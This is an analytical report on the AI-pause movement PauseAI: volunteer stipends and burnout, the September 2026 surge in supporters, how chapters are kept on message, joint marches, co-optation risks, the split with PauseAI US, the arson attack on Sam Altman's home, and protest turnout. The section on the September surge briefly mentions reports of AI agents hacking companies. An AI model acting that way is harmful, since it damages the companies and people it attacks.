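Whether a stipend helps depends largely on what the volunteer was doing before. Someone who already gives eight hours a week and pays their own train fares is clearly better off. The monthly meeting might also help them, if it gives them a chance to admit that they are struggling. Someone who gives four hours has to double that and report on it every month. The money may ease their finances, but the extra work may leave them short of time.

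The agreement's eight hours are an average, so a volunteer can make up for a quiet week later. But because PauseAI makes continued support depend on continued work, an exhausted organiser who would otherwise take two months off has a reason to keep going. A microgrant can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, since it covers the cost of an event but gives the organiser a deadline and a report to write.

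The stipend helps least for the volunteers who work the most hours. For someone volunteering forty hours a week, €175 a month is about €1 an hour. That can't pay the rent, so full-time volunteers need savings, a partner's income or some other support. When that support runs out, they may have to stop even if they enjoy the work, and whole groups may depend on them.

Sharing out the work is probably a better protection against burnout. PauseAI UK has built an online platform where volunteers can claim clearly defined tasks, form teams and record a project's progress. Someone with a free afternoon can find a suitable task and see what others have already done. If an event's organiser falls ill, another volunteer may be able to take over. Da Rui and Fournes expect the platform to make groups more resilient and are considering it for the whole federation. It still depends on people being willing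 to take on tasks, and they have not yet published results.

Volunteers also need to know how much support they can count on. In the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's post, one reader asked how PauseAI was telling volunteers and chapter organisers that it had money only until October, and what would happen to projects already under way. Fournes replied that the post was PauseAI being open about its finances, both internally and in public. He promised to remain transparent as things developed, but did not want to demotivate people by worrying them more than the situation warranted.

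His concern is reasonable, since volunteers who expect an organisation to close may leave and make closure more likely. But a long fundraising post is a poor way to inform someone who is deciding whether to give up paid work. Fournes also said nothing specific about existing projects. PauseAI's most experienced volunteers have the strongest claim to an early warning, because they are already busy and would presumably take on much of the coordination now done by paid staff if PauseAI returned to a volunteer-run structure.

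### The surge of September 2026

Before September 2026, about two hundred people a month worldwide applied to volunteer with PauseAI, already more than it could take in. Then public alarm about AI rose sharply. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and there were prominent reports of AI agents hacking companies. Foot reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, recalled that only two people had attended its first protest in 2023.

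Signing up to a campaign is much easier than volunteering, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But if only one in a hundred of 20,000 new supporters wanted to volunteer, that would be 200 more people. A single chapter would have had as many newcomers in a few days as the whole federation usually had in a month. Earlier in the year, PauseAI UK had only about twenty volunteers who regularly worked behind the scenes.

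Da Rui and Fournes had planned for a moment like this. They call it a "moment of the whirlwind", Mark and Paul Engler's term for a sudden wave of participation far beyond a movement's usual base. PauseAI had built a first version of a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Many volunteers said the message helped them understand the news and explain it to others. Explaining news to existing volunteers is a much smaller job than finding useful work for thousands of strangers.

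PauseAI UK held a protest outside Downing Street on 15 September, while the story was still in the news. Foot does not report how many of the new supporters came, and there are no figures for how many later joined a local group or were still active in November. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the chapter really grew or mainly added names to its mailing list.

The surge also came only weeks before PauseAI Global had originally expected to run out of money. Hiring and training another organiser takes time, so even a large donation in September might have come too late to help with the first wave. In late November, Gates, a former full-time grassroots organiser, still thought grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates warned that groups short of money can become too cautious to act on opportunities, and wanted new funding to reach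 them within weeks.

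## Can PauseAI reach more people and keep control of its message?

Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK in September 2026, but they help the campaign only if they end up asking for a pause, and not just complaining about AI. In its appeal for stipends around the end of 2024, PauseAI worried that it might stifle local organisers with too much control, or check them too little, in which case some might misrepresent the risks or "poison the well" for others.

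Misrepresentation was already a concern. One commenter on the appeal thought PauseAI was doing great work overall, but called the French chapter's messages "very click-baity and somewhat misleading". PauseAI now presents that chapter as its model of growth, so a chapter can be very good at organising and still worry people who care about accuracy.

### What the controls can and cannot stop

Da Rui and Fournes compare the federation to an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can act without waiting for the brain. Chapters plan most of their own work, and PauseAI relies on five controls to keep them on message.

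PauseAI controls its message first through its founding documents, which chapters may extend but not contradict. The German chapter can campaign for red lines because they are compatible with a pause. A chapter that demanded a permanent end to AI development would break the rules, since PauseAI states in its charter that it is not anti-technology and does not want development to stop for good. The documents do much less to stop chapters from leaving things out. A chapter that talked only about data centres for a year would contradict nothing, but its followers might never hear the case for a pause.

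Every member also signs a code of conduct, which gives PauseAI grounds to act against members who behave badly. But the code doesn't bind non-members who bring their own placards to a protest.

PauseAI's local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and chapters pass important or national requests to the communications director. In Germany, Benjamin Schmidt handles the important ones and contacts the global team, while his co-lead deals with policymakers. This system should keep an unprepared volunteer from speaking for the whole movement on national television, but it can't stop a reporter from interviewing someone in the crowd or changing the demand in a paraphrase. After a London rally in November 2026, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, described PauseAI UK's aim as a "temporary" suspension,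 although PauseAI had dropped that word in 2025.

PauseAI Global's strongest control over a chapter is the power to revoke its brand licence. This is appropriate when a chapter has openly rejected the mission or been taken over by another group. It is far too drastic a response to one misleading video, because PauseAI would lose the chapter's volunteers.

Revoking a licence also achieves little if the former chapter keeps its website and followers. PauseAI therefore wants central ownership of the domains, social media accounts and tools that chapters use, but da Rui and Fournes admitted in mid-2026 that this was "not complete yet". Until it is, PauseAI might have to ask an expelled chapter for the passwords to its accounts.

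### The London march of February 2026

Controlling the message is harder when PauseAI marches with groups that have a different one, as PauseAI UK did a month before the charter existed. On 28 February 2026, it led a protest with Pull the Plug, Assemble and others past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug campaigns against the present-day harms of AI and wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Assemble promotes citizens' assemblies in general. The day ended with a discussion modelled on a citizens' assembly.

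In its press release, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called the event the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Da Rui and Fournes later made the more important claim that people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the closing assembly.

An attendee disputed this in the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's post. The attendee, who was worried about extinction and approved of joint protests, said that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning existential risk. They also said that the assembly had not converged on anything. People sat at tables of about eight and shared their concerns, one person from each table read out a list, and somebody combined the lists. By this account, existential risk was on the combined list because people who already believed in it had brought it up.

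The evidence favours the attendee on the supposed agreement. More than three weeks before the march, PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, already included the demand that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause in principle. They would promise to pause only if all their competitors did too, with independent auditors checking. The organisers had therefore settled on a pause before the discussion began.

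A second marcher gave a similar account of the assembly in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026). At this marcher's table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported one point of agreement, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Extinction came first in the final summary, but as one item in a long list.

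The joint march carried the demand to some people outside PauseAI. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for that climate group, who also described herself as a mother and a creative worker, wrote, "We were asking for a pause." She may have picked this up from the placards and speeches, which would be a smaller success than people reaching the same conclusion independently.

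The complaint about the speech is harder to settle. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a reporter's account of the day, PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk, but the remarks it quotes are broader. Fournes listed safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity before calling on everyone to slow down. Irina Tavera, the organising director, warned about autonomous weapons in one speech and drew a parallel with nuclear weapons in another. Someone who remembered only one of these speeches could easily have thought that PauseAI had left out extinction.

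The second marcher heard a few references to extinction and liked Fournes's speech, but thought the other speakers drowned it out. One attacked monopolies, and another complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres. The marcher felt like an extra body at a general protest against big technology companies.

Some people thought there was too little about extinction at the protest, while some on the other side of the coalition thought there was too much. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher objected to the "doomer" rhetoric and thought the speakers and organisers were hyping AI by calling it transformative.

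### Should PauseAI start with jobs?

PauseAI has since run a second joint campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with the present-day worry of unemployment and tries to lead people on to existential risk. In France, the chapter ran a public survey that *Le Monde* reported on, published an opinion piece in *Le Nouvel Obs*, and held demonstrations in three cities at once. It also brought in six partner organisations and collected more than seventy personal testimonies.

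There is a good case for this approach. People can picture losing their job much more easily than extinction, and da Rui and Fournes argue that movements grow better when people are defending their own interests. The February march also reached new people. A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon had dominated that week's headlines, and Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about it, but the marchers who were asked had not been following it.

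A full-time PauseAI volunteer made a similar argument in reply to *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*. The volunteer said the march was for the general public, journalists and politicians, not for people who already knew the arguments. Turnout had gone up, and the volunteer thought the message had suffered little. The volunteer also argued that a fear of losing power to AI could lead naturally to a fear of extinction.

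The argument against breadth is that it also drives people away. The second marcher might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they disliked. The writer Robin Sloan joined a separate campaign's march in San Francisco in July because it made a precise demand, that every major lab commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that a march for the diffuse idea of "AI BAD" would not have attracted him. Supporters like these may be few, but they already agree with the demand.

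Newcomers bring other concerns even without a campaign about jobs. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The chapter accepts them, but keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When somebody raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. The attendee who had criticised the London speeches suggested that the Australians advise their British colleagues, and an Australian volunteer arranged for the subject to come up at a federation meeting.

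The Australian approach seems the better compromise, because it lets people join for their own reasons without changing what the chapter asks for. The jobs campaign is riskier because someone who fears unemployment might be satisfied with retraining or stronger employment law, neither of which would slow AI development. PauseAI could check this by asking the people who sent emails about jobs whether they later supported a pause. The published results for France include only activity and press coverage.

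Volunteers can also correct one another without a licence or charter. Some of the February marchers chanted "Techbros, back in the basement!", which infuriated the second marcher. PauseAI UK's members then argued at length in their group chat about whether to use the word "techbro", and one member recalled that those against it seemed to have won.

### Could somebody else take over the movement?

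A movement can keep to its message and still help its opponents. A reader commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post passed on the objection that a mass movement against AI would probably be co-opted. Companies or politicians could use the public pressure to get rules passed that entrench the largest AI developers, or that leave China alone in the lead. The original objection's example of industry capture was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator.

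Another reader answered that this could happen to any attempt at regulation, with or without a popular movement behind it. The first reader, who supports campaigning for a pause, replied that private diplomacy might still be harder to hijack than a public campaign.

Da Rui took the danger seriously and agreed that good intentions were not enough. She argued that an unorganised crowd with a shared grievance but no clear demand is the easiest to capture, and gave Occupy Wall Street as an example. PauseAI wants organised groups with a single precise demand, so that supporters notice if, for example, a minister offers voluntary guidelines instead of a pause. PauseAI also stays non-partisan, which makes it harder for one party to absorb the movement.

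A director of the Australian chapter gave the example of a volunteer who proposed guidelines for ethical investors that would take account of how much a company contributes to catastrophic risk. The director brought the idea to a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, a representative with experience in climate campaigning warned that companies could set up a sham consortium, and described similar cases of greenwashing. In this case, contact between chapters worked better than a central rule could have.

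These safeguards protect members from accepting a bad offer, but they do much less to help PauseAI influence what a government writes into law once the public has demanded action, especially as PauseAI leaves most of the drafting to policy organisations. Da Rui and Fournes also say that the pause is a means to an end and that they would back a better means if one appeared. This is sensible, but the more readily PauseAI accepts alternatives, the less useful its demand becomes as a test of whether somebody is trying to buy it off.

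### One name, two organisations

None of PauseAI Global's controls apply to PauseAI US, which is legally separate, but the public sees the same name. One reader told da Rui and Fournes that anything either organisation does reflects on the other, and that only a name change would prevent this, not a disclaimer.

The argument was mainly about Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, who uses social media to harshly criticise people in AI safety for working at AI companies or being too close to them. One person she had criticised called her posts unwarranted personal attacks, and said that PauseAI US and PauseAI Global had both refused requests to speak out against them. This person also thought PauseAI Global should not raise money without explaining how closely it had once worked with PauseAI US.

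Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended the confrontation. He and his colleagues believe that advancing AI capabilities is morally wrong, and he argued that people who join AI companies otherwise hear almost nothing but praise online. A potential donor who read Elmore's posts thought it was probably useful to have someone like her around. Another reader replied that the defence missed the point, because the complaint was about how she treated people, not her opinion of AI companies.

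PauseAI Global is in an awkward position because it asks the same AI safety community for money and expertise. Da Rui promised that Fournes, who knew the history better, would answer when he returned from leave. PauseAI gave its clearest public answer in 2026, when it formally withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. Donors can see from this where it stands, but a journalist or politician who sees the name may not know about the withdrawal.

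### Nonviolence and an open chat server

The shared name causes trouble for PauseAI US as well. On 10 April 2026, somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, and reporters contacted Elmore, who had just flown to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration. According to Goldman's *Fortune* article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), she replied that the server was public, global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising.

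According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and issued a warning. The suspect had no role in PauseAI and had never taken part in its events or campaigns. PauseAI condemned the attack and banned the suspect. A moderator began deleting the messages, as usual after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised investigators might need them. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) repeated PauseAI's description of the messages and added that Discord itself had banned the suspect.

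PauseAI treats nonviolence as a fixed principle. Da Rui and Fournes promise to publicly dissociate the group from anyone who advocates violence, and think that a slow response could be catastrophic. PauseAI US also rules out illegal protest. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled two activists who wanted to engage in civil disobedience. They then founded Stop AI, which says it removed both of them in 2025.

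These rules work best against people who reveal what they want. Stop AI says the same suspect once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would lead to a ban, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting. The rule kept the forum peaceful but didn't help anyone predict what the suspect might do next. PauseAI's server is quiet enough for moderators to read almost everything, but judging an ambiguous message from a stranger is much harder than reading it.

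The attack also renewed an argument about PauseAI's central message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

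PauseAI answers that frightened people will look for something to do, and that a peaceful movement gives them company and a constructive outlet. This is plausible for volunteers who reach a local group, but the suspect spent two years on the server without reaching one. If PauseAI is right about the value of company, it has another reason to worry that newcomers arrive faster than it can take them in.

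### Turnout from 2023 to November 2026

The attack did not stop PauseAI's protests from growing.

| Protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|
| Brussels, May 2023 | A handful |
| London, 2023 | 2 |
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| Brussels, 23 February 2026 | Around 100 |
| London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at its peak |
| London, 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 |

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Foot that he was one of the two people at the first London protest. Around the end of 2024, a donor commenting on PauseAI's appeal did not think any of its protests had yet brought 100 people to one place. Pull the Plug gave Transformer a figure of 500 for the February march, but this covered the whole day, including the assembly. The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK wrote of "thousands", far above every other estimate.

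The November marchers, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The turnout figure comes from Ciudad CCS, which does not say who counted. If the count is right, turnout more than tripled in under nine months. PauseAI UK had estimated that its protests doubled in size about every seven months. At that rate, only about 700 people would have marched in November.

PauseAI's own following may have grown even more, because many of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug. PauseAI UK thought the two groups were equally represented, while one attendee guessed from the event sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people. On those estimates, PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 people. The November rally, however, followed the surge in September. Even if every marcher had come from that surge, they would have been at most one in twenty of the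 new supporters.

Two weeks later, Pull the Plug held its own march with Extinction Rebellion. Its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and called for regulation and democratic oversight without mentioning a pause or extinction. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that hundreds took part. The two turnouts are not a fair test of the two messages, because PauseAI UK had a much larger list of recent supporters to invite. But PauseAI UK evidently no longer needs a broader coalition to draw a crowd.
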